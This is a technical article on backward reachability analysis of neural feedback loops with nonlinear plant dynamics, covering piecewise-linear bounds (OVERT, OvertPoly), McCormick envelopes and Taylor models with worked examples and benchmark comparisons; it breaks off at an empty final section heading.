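# Backward reachability of neural feedback loops with nonlinear plant dynamics

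## The task, and what a nonlinear plant changes

A neural feedback loop is a physical system controlled by a neural network. At regular intervals, the network reads the system's state, such as its position, speed and angle, and returns a control input, such as a steering command. The state and input together determine the system's next state. Engineers have trained such networks for quadrotors, legged robots and cars. Ordinary training doesn't guarantee how the loop will behave, and reachability analysis is one way to obtain a guarantee. Forward reachability starts from the system's possible initial states and computes where they lead. Backward reachability starts from a set of states of interest, such as an obstacle or a goal, and computes the earlier states from which the network would drive the system into that set.

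Backward analysis can prove a system safe in some cases where forward analysis fails. Rober, Everett and How (2022), in *Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Loops*, describe a robot that passes above or below an obstacle depending on its exact starting position. Many forward tools represent the robot's possible states at each time step with a single convex set, which must contain the straight line between any two of its points. A convex set that covers both routes also covers the obstacle between them, so the tool cannot prove that the robot is safe, even though it is. Backward analysis starts from the obstacle and finds the states that lead into it. These lie outside the starting region, which proves that the robot is safe. Backward analysis has still received far less attention, partly because the known techniques scale poorly, as Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) point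 out in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*.

### The loop and its sets

Time runs in steps. The plant is the system under control, and a next-state function p describes it:

xₜ₊₁ = p(xₜ, uₜ)

Here xₜ is the state, a list of n numbers, and uₜ is the control input. The trained network π is the controller and sets uₜ = π(xₜ). Substituting this into the plant p gives the closed-loop map f(x) = p(x, π(x)), which takes each state to its successor. In practice p often comes from a differential equation discretized into time steps of length δ. For example, *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) writes the next state as x + (F(x) + Bπ(x) + ε)δ, where F holds the physics, B determines how the input enters and ε is a disturbance. A proof about such a system covers the states only at the time steps, not between them.

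Let T be the target set and D the operating domain, the region assumed to hold every relevant earlier state. The backprojection set contains the states that this particular controller sends into the target in one step:

P(T) = { x ∈ D : f(x) ∈ T }

For k steps, apply f k times before testing for membership in T. The backreachable set is more generous. It contains every state from which some allowed input would do, whether or not the network would ever choose it:

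R(T) = { x ∈ D : p(x, u) ∈ T for some u ∈ U }

where U is the set of allowed inputs. As long as the controller respects its limits, R(T) contains P(T). Since R(T) does not depend on the network at all, it is the easier set to bound, and it tells the analyst where to look for P(T). The names vary between papers, which is a nuisance: Akinwande and colleagues use "backward reachable set" for the set that belongs to the specific network, the one here called the backprojection set.

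The operating domain is a real assumption, because the target alone doesn't determine which earlier states are practical. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober, Katz and colleagues, 2022) explains that a vehicle at an absurdly high speed could reach the obstacle from very far away, so without limits on speed the result would include all those distant positions.

### A small example with an exact answer

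One example is small enough to solve by hand and still shows most of the trouble. The state is a single number, and

next state = 0.5x² + u, with u = −0.5·ReLU(x)

ReLU, the most common building block of such networks, returns its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise, so this controller is a network with one neuron. The operating domain is [−2, 3] and the target is [0.5, 1].

For x ≤ 0 the controller outputs zero and the next state is 0.5x². It lies in the target when 1 ≤ x² ≤ 2, so x must lie in [−1.414, −1]. For x > 0 the next state is 0.5x² − 0.5x, and the condition becomes 1 ≤ x² − x ≤ 2. The left inequality holds from x = (1 + √5)/2 ≈ 1.618 upward, the right one up to x = 2. The exact backprojection set is therefore

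P(T) = [−1.414, −1] ∪ [1.618, 2]

Over the whole domain, the controller's output ranges from −1.5 to 0. If those are also the control limits, the backreachable set is [−2, −1] ∪ [1, 2.236], nearly three times as long in total. It includes states that the controller does not drive into the target, such as 1.2. Zero input would move that state to 0.72, inside the target, but the controller applies −0.6 and moves it to 0.12.

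Most methods report a box, which in one dimension is a single interval. The smallest interval containing P(T), its hull, is [−1.414, 2]. The hull has length 3.414, but the two pieces of P(T) have a total length of only 0.796. The gap between −1 and 1.618 makes up 77% of the hull, and every state in it is safe for the next step. The state 0, for instance, stays where it is, but an analyst who had only the hull could not certify it as safe.

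### What an outer set proves, and what an inner set proves

Exact answers like this one are rare, so the analyst instead computes an outer set, which contains all of P(T), or an inner set, which lies wholly within it. *BernBRS* (Albool and Shoukry, 2026) states that an input outside the outer set is guaranteed to miss the target and an input inside the inner set is guaranteed to hit it.

Outer sets are therefore useful for avoiding obstacles. If the starting region touches neither the obstacle itself nor any of the outer sets for steps 1 to k, the system stays clear of the obstacle for k steps. Inner sets are useful for reaching goals. If the whole starting region lies in the inner set for step k, the system is in the goal at step k. Neither converse holds. A state inside an outer set may be harmless, as 0 is in the example, and a state outside an inner set may still reach the goal. Rober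 and colleagues at one point describe over-approximations as a check on whether states are *guaranteed* to go to an obstacle, but such a set contains every state that *could* go there, as the earlier paper on linear plants describes it.

The distinction between "could" and "must" also applies when the sets are built from imperfect bounds. A relaxation replaces a function with a simpler relation that contains its graph, so a state has a range of possible successors instead of one. States with at least one of those successors in the target form an outer set, and states with all of them in the target form an inner set. If the bounds on the example's plant were loose by 0.1 in each direction, the outer set would hold every state whose true successor lies in [0.4, 1.1], which gives [−1.483, −0.894] ∪ [1.525, 2.065]. The inner set would require a true successor in [0.6, 0.9], which leaves [−1.342,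 −1.095] ∪ [1.704, 1.932]. A physical disturbance of the same size has the same effect, and Akinwande and colleagues define their predecessors in these terms, as the states that may reach a set and the states that must.

### Why the controller runs forward only

For many systems without networks, a forward analysis can be turned into a backward one with little more than a change of variables. Mitchell (2006), in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis*, states that forward and backward algorithms are interchangeable if trajectories are well-posed in reverse time. Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021), in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*, note that network controllers complicate this conversion. The example fails Mitchell's condition because a next state of 0.75 has two possible predecessors, −1.225 and 1.823.

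Two features of neural networks make backward reachability difficult. ReLU sends every negative number to zero, so an output of zero corresponds to infinitely many inputs, and a set propagated backward through the neuron can become unbounded. The weight matrices between layers may also be singular or non-square, in which case they have no inverse.

The backward set is well defined despite both features, and it is computable for networks with piecewise-linear activations. Forets and Schilling (2023), in *The inverse problem for neural networks*, compute it layer by layer. For a layer y = Wx + b and a polyhedron Cy ≤ d (a set cut out by flat faces), the set of inputs that map into the polyhedron is CWx ≤ d − Cb. Computing this requires matrix multiplication but no inverse. The ReLUs make the computation slow, because each one splits the set into a part where the neuron is active and a part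 where it is inactive. For k layers of n neurons, the number of pieces can grow like 2 to the power kn, which is about a million for two layers of ten neurons. In general, the exact computation is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, according to *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026).

The usual solution is to model the network in its forward direction. The analyst treats the earlier state x as an unknown, writes constraints that tie x to the controller's output and the output to the next state, requires the next state to lie in the target, and uses a solver to find which values of x remain possible. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (2025) takes the same approach for networks on their own, deriving both inner and outer sets from forward linear bounds. This kind of problem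 came from outside control engineering. *Guaranteed Nonlinear Parameter Estimation via Interval Computations* (Jaulin and Walter, 1993) treated the search for all model parameters consistent with measured data as "set inversion" and solved it approximately but with guarantees.

### What linearity gave

With a linear plant the scheme is cheap. The next state is Ax + Bu + c, and if the target is the polyhedron Hy ≤ h, then "the next state lies in the target" reads

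HAx + HBu ≤ h − Hc

This is a list of linear inequalities in x and u, and A need not be invertible. The controller is still nonlinear, but forward analysis tools can enclose it between two affine functions (linear functions plus a constant) over a given region. Rober and colleagues bound the backreachable set, enclose the controller over it, and then minimise and maximise each state coordinate subject to all the constraints. Each minimisation or maximisation is a linear program, which solvers can solve quickly to a guaranteed global optimum. Solving two programs per coordinate gives a box that contains the backprojection set.

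We can make the example's plant linear by replacing it with x + u and keeping the same controller, domain and target. On [−2, 3] the controller satisfies −0.3x − 0.6 ≤ u ≤ −0.5x. Adding the constraint 0.5 ≤ x + u ≤ 1 and solving for the smallest and largest x gives [1, 2.286]. The exact answer is [1, 2], so all the error comes from the bounds on the controller. Even that error can be avoided, with tradeoffs. In *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023) obtain the exact backward set in closed form for a linear plant with a ReLU network.

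### What a nonlinear plant takes away

With the squared term restored, the constraint becomes 0.5 ≤ 0.5x² + u ≤ 1, and the set of pairs (x, u) that satisfy it is not convex. The set contains (−1, 0) and (1, 0), which both lead to 0.5, but not their midpoint (0, 0), which leads to 0. A linear program therefore cannot describe the set exactly, even before the network is included.

To compute an outer set, the optimisation over the constraint has to be global, or at least come with a proven bound on the optimum. A general nonlinear solver may stop at a local optimum and miss part of the set. For example, a solver looking for the smallest x in the example's backprojection set, starting at 1.8, may stop at 1.618 because no smaller value nearby is feasible. The reported interval would be [1.618, 2], which omits the states between −1.414 and −1 that also enter the target. Those unsafe states would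 then be certified as safe.

A nonlinear plant also changes the shape of the backward reachable set. The network alone can make the set disconnected. Forets and Schilling trained a small ReLU network to imitate the parabola x²/20 and asked which inputs give outputs between 100 and 105; they found two intervals far apart, one negative and one positive. The nonlinear plant adds curvature. If the next value of some coordinate is x₁² + x₂² and the target asks for a value between 0.5 and 1, the earlier states form a ring with no flat sides. The exact method for linear plants cannot represent this ring because it uses hybrid zonotopes, which are in effect finite unions of flat-faced pieces. In *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2023) therefore compute outer approximations for nonlinear plants.

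The remedy is to relax the plant as well, and the relaxation must contain the plant's whole graph over the region in question, not just fit it well. Albool and Shoukry's most ambitious control example is a simulated running robot, the Half-Cheetah, for which they analyse a linearised version of the closed loop. Their bounds are rigorous for the linearised version, but they say they tested its relation to the simulator only empirically. A relaxation with proven upper and lower bounds extends the guarantee to the plant itself, though it introduces some slack, which is the gap between the two bounds.

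### The order of work

A complete analysis of a nonlinear loop goes through six steps.

1. Bound the plant over the operating domain, for instance with piecewise-linear functions above and below each nonlinear term.

2. Encode the controller. A ReLU network fits exactly into a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers and can record which neurons are active. Affine bounds are cheaper and looser.

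3. Solve for the set, by minimising and maximising each coordinate of the earlier state subject to the next state lying in the target.

4. Tighten it. The box from step 3 is usually smaller than the domain on which the plant's bounds were valid, so the analyst can bound the plant again over the box alone, with less slack, and solve again.

5. Repeat over time. A concrete computation takes the box just found as the next target. A symbolic computation encodes several steps in one problem and simplifies only the final set. The choice can matter enormously, even with no error in the plant model. In the example, the states that reach the target in exactly three steps form the short interval [2.733, 2.818]. Going back one step at a time and replacing each result with its hull gives [−2, 2.818], which is 96% of the domain.

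6. Check the result. Simulation is a cheap test: a single state that enters the target from outside a supposed outer set refutes it. The domain needs checking as well. From −2.2 the example moves to 2.42, then to 1.718, then to 0.617, which is inside the target. No analysis on [−2, 3] will ever report that state, and if the real system can start there, the proof does not cover it.

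## Bounding the plant with piecewise-linear functions

A single MILP can encode both the ReLU network and piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds on the plant. Taylor models, which instead enclose the plant with a polynomial plus an error interval, cannot be encoded directly because MILP constraints must be linear. The main tool for computing piecewise-linear bounds is OVERT, an algorithm built for forward analysis. Its bounds work equally well for backward analysis because they describe only the plant.

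### The bound on x²

On an interval [a, b], the chord joining the two ends of the parabola x² lies above it, and the tangent at the midpoint lies below it:

(a + b)x − (a + b)²/4 ≤ x² ≤ (a + b)x − ab

Both lines have slope a + b, so they are parallel, and the slack between them is the same at every x:

(a + b)²/4 − ab = (b − a)²/4

Halving the interval therefore quarters the slack, and m equal pieces bring it down to (b − a)²/(4m²). The example plant, 0.5x² + u, halves x² and so halves the slack as well. On its operating domain [−2, 3] the figures are:

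| Pieces | Width of each | Slack in x² | Slack in next state | Next states allowed from x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 6.25 | 3.125 | [−0.125, 3] |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1.563 | 0.781 | [−0.281, 0.5] |
| 4 | 1.25 | 0.391 | 0.195 | [−0.008, 0.188] |

The true next state from 0 is 0. With one piece, the allowed range covers the target [0.5, 1], so the analyst cannot rule out state 0. With two pieces, the range still touches the target at 0.5. With four, it no longer does, and the analyst can certify that state 0 misses the target on the next step. Reducing the slack in x² to 0.01 would take 25 pieces.

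The lower end of the range gets worse when one piece is split into two, because the single tangent touches the parabola at 0.5, close to 0, while the two shorter pieces have their tangents at −0.75 and 1.75. Keeping all three tangents avoids this loss, since a tangent to a convex function never rises above it. The upper bound takes more computation because each chord is valid only between its own endpoints, so the program needs binary variables to record which piece x is in.

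The same calculation applies to any function that is convex or concave on [a, b] and whose second derivative is at most M in absolute value. The gap between its chord and its midpoint tangent is at most M(b − a)²/8. Glunt, Siefert and colleagues (2024) use this expression in *Error Bounds for Compositions of Piecewise Affine Approximations* to bound the error of the chord alone.

### How OVERT builds its bounds

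Real plants have several variables and more than one nonlinear term. Sidrane, Maleki and colleagues (2021), in *OVERT*, reduce them to the one-variable case by rewriting. The algorithm takes an expression apart, gives each intermediate result a name, and stops when every equation is either linear or a function of one variable. Their example is sin(x² + y − log z), with x, y and z each between 1 and 2. With the variables renumbered, it becomes:

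- v₁ = x²
- v₂ = log z
- v₃ = v₁ + y − v₂
- result = sin v₃

Only the square, the logarithm and the sine need bounds; the linear equation goes into the program unchanged. Each bound holds over an interval computed with interval arithmetic. Here v₁ lies in [1, 4] and v₂ in [0, 0.693], so v₃ lies in [1.307, 6].

Next, OVERT splits each interval wherever the function switches between convex and concave. The sine switches at π, so its interval is split into [1.307, π] and [π, 6]. Where the function is convex, chords bound it from above and tangents bound it from below. The reverse holds where it is concave. OVERT can identify the switching points for sines, cosines, exponentials, logarithms, powers and a few other functions.

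Within each stretch, OVERT places the breakpoints to minimise the area between the bound and the function. For chords, this leads to a simple condition: the slope of the function at each breakpoint must equal the slope of the line joining the two neighbouring breakpoints,

f′(xᵢ) = (f(xᵢ₊₁) − f(xᵢ₋₁)) / (xᵢ₊₁ − xᵢ₋₁)

For x², the condition gives equal spacing, so OVERT would use the chords in the table above. For the sine on [0, π/2] with two chords, the condition requires cos x = 2/π, which puts the breakpoint at 0.881. This is to the right of the midpoint, where the sine bends more sharply.

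The upper bound on the same stretch consists of two tangents to the sine, at 0 and π/2. They meet at x = 1, where the bound is 1 and the sine is 0.841. OVERT makes the outermost tangents touch the function at the ends of the stretch, because midpoint tangents would miss it there and the bound would jump where a concave stretch meets a convex one. Midpoint tangents would be tighter, however. Sidrane and colleagues prove that, among all single tangents to a concave function over an interval, the midpoint tangent encloses the least area. For x², OVERT needs one extra segment to match them, since its n tangents have the same largest gap as n − 1 midpoint tangents.

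A numerical solver finds the breakpoints and may miss the best positions. A chord of a convex function lies above the function wherever the chord's endpoints are, so a badly placed breakpoint makes the bound looser but still valid. Sidrane's *Solving Difficult Reachability Problems in JuMP.jl* describes optimality as "not needed but always a perk". Misplaced tangents can leave a jump in the bound, which OVERT repairs by moving the segments outward. Finally, OVERT shifts the upper bound up and the lower bound down by a small amount ε so that rounding errors cannot push either one across the function. In the paper's pendulum example, ε is 0.01.

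### Choosing the tolerance

OVERT takes a given number of segments per stretch and finds the tightest bound possible with that number. Analysts usually want to set an error tolerance instead and use as few segments as possible. Glunt and colleagues give two methods for this. One uses repeated bisection to place each breakpoint as far along as the tolerance permits. The other calculates the next breakpoint from a bound on the third derivative, which is much faster but may use more segments. The resulting chords don't bound the function on both sides, but adding and subtracting the tolerance gives valid upper and lower bounds.

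In their experiments, Sidrane and colleagues used enough segments to keep the largest relative error below 2%. Tighter bounds add binary variables to the program, but the team found that solve time depended far more on the neural network's binary variables than on the plant's. Adding a few segments to the plant's bounds may therefore increase solve time only slightly.

For their FABRIC experiments, Akinwande and colleagues ran OVERT with N = 2, a relative tolerance of 0.005 and an absolute tolerance of 0.0001. The absolute tolerance matters wherever a function passes through zero, because any gap there is an infinite relative error. They do not explain how a fixed N and a tolerance work together. If N is the number of segments per stretch, as in OVERT, two segments cannot meet such a tolerance on a wide interval. For example, the two tangents to the sine above leave a gap of 0.16. Anyone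 repeating such an analysis should measure the largest gap over the actual domain rather than infer it from the settings.

### Products, and what rewriting costs

A car moving at speed v and heading θ changes its first coordinate at the rate v·cos θ. Naming c = cos θ deals with the cosine but leaves the product v·c, which is a function of two variables. OVERT turns products into sums with logarithms:

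v·c = exp(log v + log c), for v, c > 0

A cosine can be zero or negative, so OVERT first shifts and scales each factor to run from ξ to 1 + ξ, where ξ is a small positive number. Write v = α + Δv·v̂ and c = β + Δc·ĉ, where Δv and Δc are the widths of the original ranges and v̂ and ĉ are the rescaled factors. Multiplying out gives

v·c = αβ + αΔc·ĉ + βΔv·v̂ + ΔvΔc·v̂ĉ

Only the last term is nonlinear, and v̂ĉ = exp(log v̂ + log ĉ). Bounding v·cos θ therefore requires bounds on four one-variable functions: a cosine, two logarithms and an exponential. The logarithms need closely spaced breakpoints near ξ, the left end of their range, where the second derivative is −1/ξ². With ξ = 0.1, the second derivative is about 120 times as large in magnitude there as at the right end.

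Errors also accumulate when functions are composed, and Glunt and colleagues give a bound on the total. If the inner function's approximation is off by at most e, and the outer function's approximation is off by at most τ and has slopes no steeper than d, the composition is off by at most τ + d·e. For (sin(1/x))² on [1, 3], their approximations of the reciprocal, the sine and the square have errors of up to 0.05, 0.034 and 0.066, which gives a total bound of 0.151. They describe such bounds as quite conservative, so the actual error may be well below that.

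The rule can be used to estimate the error in the product v·cos θ. Suppose the bounds on both logarithms and the exponential are accurate to 0.01. The exponential's slope here is at most about 1, so v̂ĉ is accurate to about 0.03. Scaling back multiplies this error by ΔvΔc. If the speed can vary by 10 metres per second and the cosine by 2, the error in v·cos θ can reach about 0.6 metres per second, not counting the error in the cosine itself. Over a time step of 0.2 seconds, this shifts the car's predicted position by up to about 12 centimetres.

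Rewriting has the advantage of preserving the links between terms. The car's other coordinate changes at the rate v·sin θ, and both products use the same variables v and θ in the program, so the heading must be the same for both coordinates.

Relaxing the functions is also much faster than reasoning about them directly. Sidrane and colleagues compared their method, OVERT, with dReal, a general solver for nonlinear constraints. To prove that a network-controlled pendulum stays within its limits for 25 steps, OVERT took 77 seconds, while dReal had not finished after 12 hours. On TORA, a cart steadied by a rotating weight, OVERT took 79 seconds for 15 steps and dReal took about three and a half hours. Bounds within 2% were tight enough to prove both properties.

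### Polyhedral enclosures

*Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) bounds a function of several variables as a whole. Its algorithm, OvertPoly, still uses OVERT to bound the one-variable parts, but combines those bounds into a single solid shape around the function's graph instead of linking them through a chain of constraints.

The algorithm covers the domain with a grid of points and stores a lower value L(p) and an upper value U(p) at each grid point p. It divides the domain into simplices with corners at grid points. These are line segments in one dimension, triangles in two and tetrahedra in three. The division is a Delaunay triangulation, meaning no grid point lies inside the circle or sphere through the corners of any simplex. Above each simplex, the lower and upper values at the corners span a polyhedron. The union of these polyhedra is the enclosure, which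 must contain the function's whole graph.

For x² on [−2, 3] with two pieces, the grid points are −2, 0.5 and 3. The upper values are 4, 0.25 and 9, which lie on the parabola, and the lower values are each 1.5625 less. The enclosure consists of two parallelograms that share an edge at x = 0.5.

A two-dimensional grid has more than one Delaunay triangulation because the four corners of each rectangle lie on one circle, so either diagonal is allowed. Akinwande and colleagues therefore require the enclosure to contain the graph whichever triangulation the program uses.

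To add two functions, OvertPoly puts both on the same grid, then adds their lower bounds together and their upper bounds together. To subtract one function from another, it subtracts the second's upper bound from the first's lower bound to get the new lower bound, and the second's lower bound from the first's upper bound to get the new upper bound. Multiplication is harder because the product of two linear functions is not linear. OvertPoly replaces each factor's bounds with constants over every grid cell, multiplies the intervals, and gives each grid point the weakest bounds from all the cells that meet there.

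This can be very loose. Let v lie in [1, 2] and c in [0, 1], with one cell covering the whole range. The product vc lies between 0 and 2, so the slack is 2 everywhere. Splitting both ranges in half gives four cells, whose intervals have widths between 0.75 and 1.25. But the grid point in the middle belongs to all four cells. Its bounds are the lowest lower bound and the highest upper bound among them, so its slack is still 2.

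A McCormick envelope does much better. It bounds a product v·c by four linear inequalities built from the ends of the two ranges:

- v·c ≥ v₋c + c₋v − v₋c₋
- v·c ≥ v₊c + c₊v − v₊c₊
- v·c ≤ v₋c + c₊v − v₋c₊
- v·c ≤ v₊c + c₋v − v₊c₋

The minus and plus signs mark the lower and upper ends of each range. At the centre of the single cell, where v = 1.5 and c = 0.5, the inequalities give a range of [0.5, 1] around the true value of 0.75. The slack is at most ΔvΔc/2, which is 0.5 here. Halving both ranges cuts this bound to 0.125, so it shrinks with the square of the cell size, as the slack in x² does. Akinwande and colleagues compared McCormick envelopes with interval arithmetic over five steps of the unicycle, their model of a car. The envelopes gave a final set 56% smaller in volume, and the run took 24 seconds instead of 20.

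### The mixed-integer form, and growth with dimension

To put an enclosure into a MILP, OvertPoly writes the state x as a weighted average of the grid points pⱼ:

x = Σ λⱼpⱼ, with λⱼ ≥ 0 and Σ λⱼ = 1

The same weights determine the bounds on the function's value y:

Σ λⱼL(pⱼ) ≤ y ≤ Σ λⱼU(pⱼ)

Each simplex has a binary variable that indicates whether x lies in it. At most one of these variables may equal 1, and only the corners of the chosen simplex may have non-zero weights. Without this restriction, the solver could write x = 0.5 as an equal mixture of −2 and 3. The upper bound on x² there would then be 6.5 instead of 0.25, and the extra grid point would not tighten it.

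The number of simplices grows steeply with the number of variables. Four pieces per axis give 4ⁿ cells in n dimensions, and the standard way of dividing each cell along its diagonal gives n! simplices. Akinwande and colleagues also describe a compact form, which numbers the simplices in binary and so needs only about log₂ of that many binary variables. It gives every simplex its own set of n + 1 weights, however, and these multiply instead:

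| Variables in the function | Simplices (one binary each in the basic form) | Binaries in the compact form | Weights in the compact form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 32 | 5 | 96 |
| 3 | 384 | 9 | 1,536 |
| 4 | 6,144 | 13 | 30,720 |
| 6 | 2,949,120 | 22 | 20,643,840 |

Rewriting avoids this growth. A product of six variables becomes six logarithms and one exponential, which take 28 pieces in total if each function uses four. Glunt and colleagues say they break functions down to avoid exponential scaling. *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition* (2023) likewise reduces functions to parts with one or two inputs, then applies special-ordered-set approximations, which interpolate between points on the function.

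In practice, the count depends on how many variables occur together in a function, not on the total number of state variables. The unicycle has four state variables, but v·cos θ involves only two. The adaptive cruise control benchmark, in which a car follows another at a safe distance, has six, and each update equation uses two or three. OvertPoly includes only the constraints that each equation depends on, which cut the solve time on that benchmark from 186 seconds to 12. For functions of two variables, an enclosure can require less computation, since a few dozen triangles replace two logarithms, an exponential and the variables that connect them.

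The compact form reduced solve time by 32% on TORA and 16% on the unicycle, which is less than you would expect from its binary count. Akinwande and colleagues conclude that binary variables are not the main factor in solve times.

### What the forward experiments measured

Akinwande and colleagues tested OvertPoly on forward reachability against OVERTVerify, which combines OVERT's rewriting with a MILP solver. For each benchmark, they recorded the time to a verdict and the volume of the final reachable set. A smaller volume means a tighter bound.

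| Benchmark | OvertPoly, seconds | OVERTVerify, seconds | Extra volume with OvertPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1.1 | 0.7 | 0.5% |
| Cruise control | 12 | 111 | 1.5% |
| TORA | 562 | 984 | 3.5% |
| Unicycle | 3,941 | 16,348 | 59% |

How much tightness OvertPoly loses depends on the type of nonlinearity. In cruise control and TORA, every nonlinear term is a square or a sine of a single variable, so both tools start from much the same OVERT bounds and OvertPoly loses very little tightness. The unicycle model multiplies speed by a sine and a cosine, and OvertPoly's enclosures are markedly looser there, even with McCormick envelopes. With newly trained controllers for the unicycle, OvertPoly was four to seven times faster and its sets were between 1.3 and 2.3 times as large.

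Both tendencies were stronger on a model of an aircraft's attitude, which involves products in a six-dimensional state space. When the tools encoded several steps in one problem, OVERTVerify took more than three hours at three steps, while OvertPoly stayed below that limit even at 20. By then, however, OvertPoly's sets were several orders of magnitude larger, which may make them too loose to prove anything.

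The paper concludes that OvertPoly significantly improves both computation time and precision over existing tools. The precision claim holds against CORA, which propagates sets forward through the system without solving a MILP. CORA was the fastest tool on the pendulum and cruise control, but its sets were far larger, and it failed to verify TORA and crashed on the unicycle. OvertPoly was less precise than OVERTVerify on every benchmark. It is sensible to start with OvertPoly's enclosures and switch to OVERTVerify's rewriting if the proof fails by a small margin and the plant contains products.

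### Where the bounds hold

All these bounds are valid only on the domain the analyst built them for. On [−2, 3], the chord above x² is x + 6. At x = −2.2, outside this domain, the chord gives 3.8, which is less than x² = 4.84. In the example loop, the relaxed plant would allow next states from −2.2 only up to 1.9, while the true next state is 2.42. If the target were around 2.42, an analysis that used these bounds at −2.2 would declare a dangerous state safe. The program must therefore confine x to the domain.

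The same condition applies to every intermediate variable. The interval for v₃ in the rewritten sine has to contain every value that x² + y − log z can take. If the control input enters the plant nonlinearly, its interval has to contain every output the network can produce over the domain. The function also has to be split at every change of curvature, because a chord drawn across one can cross the function. OvertPoly's implementation locates these changes with a root finder that is guaranteed to enclose all of them.

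In forward analysis, OVERT builds new bounds at each step over the reachable set it has just computed, which is often small. A backward analysis has no such set, because the earlier states are the unknowns. Akinwande and colleagues therefore begin their backward computation with enclosures over the entire operating domain, so the slack depends on the size of that domain rather than the size of the backprojection set. In the example, one piece over [−2, 3] has a slack of 6.25 in x². One piece over [−1.414, −1], the left-hand part of the exact backprojection set, would have a slack of 0.043, about 146 times less.

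## Bounding the plant with Taylor models

Halving an interval reduces the slack of a piecewise-linear bound by a factor of four and that of a cubic Taylor model by a factor of about sixteen, because the Taylor model follows the function's curvature as well as its slope. This advantage disappears on wide intervals.

### Polynomial plus remainder

A Taylor model of a function f over a domain is a pair (p, I), where p is a polynomial and I is an interval, such that

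f(x) ∈ p(x) + I for every x in the domain

The slack is the width of the remainder interval I, which is the same at every x. The example plant, 0.5x² + u, is a second-degree polynomial, so a second-degree Taylor model of it has no remainder.

For other functions, p is usually the Taylor polynomial of degree k about a centre c, and I comes from the Lagrange remainder. The error at x equals f⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾(ξ)(x − c)ᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1)! for some ξ between c and x. We can bound this error without finding ξ by bounding f⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ over the whole interval.

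Chen, Sankaranarayanan and Ábrahám, in *Under-approximate Flowpipes for Non-linear Continuous Systems*, give the rules for combining models. For a sum, add the polynomials and add the intervals. For a product, write B(p) for an interval that contains the range of p, and r for the terms of p₁p₂ above the chosen degree. The product's model is then

(p₁p₂ − r, I₁·B(p₂) + I₂·B(p₁) + I₁·I₂ + B(r))

The remainder for the car's v·cos θ depends on which terms the analyst keeps. Suppose v lies between 0 and 10 metres per second and θ between −0.5 and 0.5 radians. The cosine has the model 1 − θ²/2 with remainder [0, 0.0026], and v needs no remainder. Multiplying the two gives v − vθ²/2 with remainder [0, 0.026]. With the logarithms and exponential each accurate to 0.01, OVERT's rewriting gives an error of about 0.04 over the same ranges, plus the error in the cosine. But if the analyst keeps only terms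 up to degree two in the Taylor model, with v measured from its midpoint of 5, the cubic term moves into the remainder and accounts for almost all of its new range, [−0.625, 0.651].

Composing two functions means substituting the inner model into the outer polynomial, applying the two rules, and adding the outer remainder. The inner model's whole range must lie inside the outer model's domain. Composition multiplies the inner remainder by roughly the outer function's slope, much as in Glunt and colleagues' rule for piecewise-linear functions.

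Taylor models also scale better with the number of variables than grids do. A polynomial of degree four in six variables has 210 coefficients, while a grid with four pieces per axis would have nearly three million simplices. The number of coefficients still grows quickly, and twelve variables, enough for a quadrotor, need 1,820 for each output.

### The sine on a short and a long interval

The cubic Taylor model of the sine about zero is x − x³/6. The fourth-degree term is zero, so the error is at most |x|⁵/120. This bound is at most 0.00026 on [−0.5, 0.5] and 2.025 on [−3, 3]. The slack is twice the error bound because the error can have either sign. For comparison, the straight-line bounds below use a chord and a midpoint tangent on each piece, with a breakpoint at zero because the sine's curvature changes sign there.

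| Bound on sin x | Slack on [−0.5, 0.5] | Slack on [−3, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| Cubic Taylor model about 0 | 0.0005 | 4.05 |
| One straight piece on each side of 0 | 0.010 | 0.96 |
| Four equal pieces on each side of 0 | 0.0009 | 0.069 |

On the short interval, the cubic Taylor model is tighter than the eight straight pieces. On the long interval, it is looser than the trivial bound −1 ≤ sin x ≤ 1, which has a slack of 2. At x = 3, the cubic model allows values as low as −3.5. Raising the degree reduces the slack to 0.87 at degree five, 0.11 at degree seven and 0.009 at degree nine, where the Taylor model first becomes tighter than the eight pieces.

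The sine's Taylor series converges everywhere, but a truncated expansion can still be inaccurate far from its center. *Learning Nonlinear Continuous-Time Systems for Formal Uncertainty Propagation and Probabilistic Evaluation* (2026) makes this point about truncated Taylor expansions in general. It encloses the moving set in a chain of boxes and starts a new expansion in each. Backward analysis likewise has to split its operating domain and expand separately in each cell.

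### Conservative linearisation

A Taylor model of degree one consists of two parallel planes, which a MILP can use directly. The method based on it is called conservative linearisation. Althoff, Stursberg and Buss use it for forward analysis in *Reachability Analysis of Nonlinear Systems with Uncertain Parameters using Conservative Linearization*. They linearise the system locally, bound the linearisation error with Lagrange remainders, and add the error to the linear system as an uncertain input. If the error grows too large, they split the reachable set.

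For a plant p(x, u), choose a nominal state x̃ and input ũ. Let A and B be the matrices of derivatives of p with respect to state and input at that point, and let c = p(x̃, ũ) − Ax̃ − Bũ. Take a box around the point and stack its half-widths in a vector r. For coordinate i of the next state, let Hᵢ hold the largest absolute value that each second derivative takes in the box. Then

p(x, u) ∈ Ax + Bu + c + [−e, e], where eᵢ = ½ rᵀHᵢr

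In the running example, the domain [−2, 3] has its centre at 0.5 and a half-width of 2.5, so e = 3.125 and the slack is 6.25. This is twice the slack of 3.125 in the next state from one chord and one tangent. The bound is looser because the formula uses only the size of the second derivative and ignores its sign. The parabola never falls below its tangent, so the true error is in [0, 3.125]. An analyst who knows the sign of the curvature should use it to get this tighter bound.

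### Backward sets for designing a tracking controller

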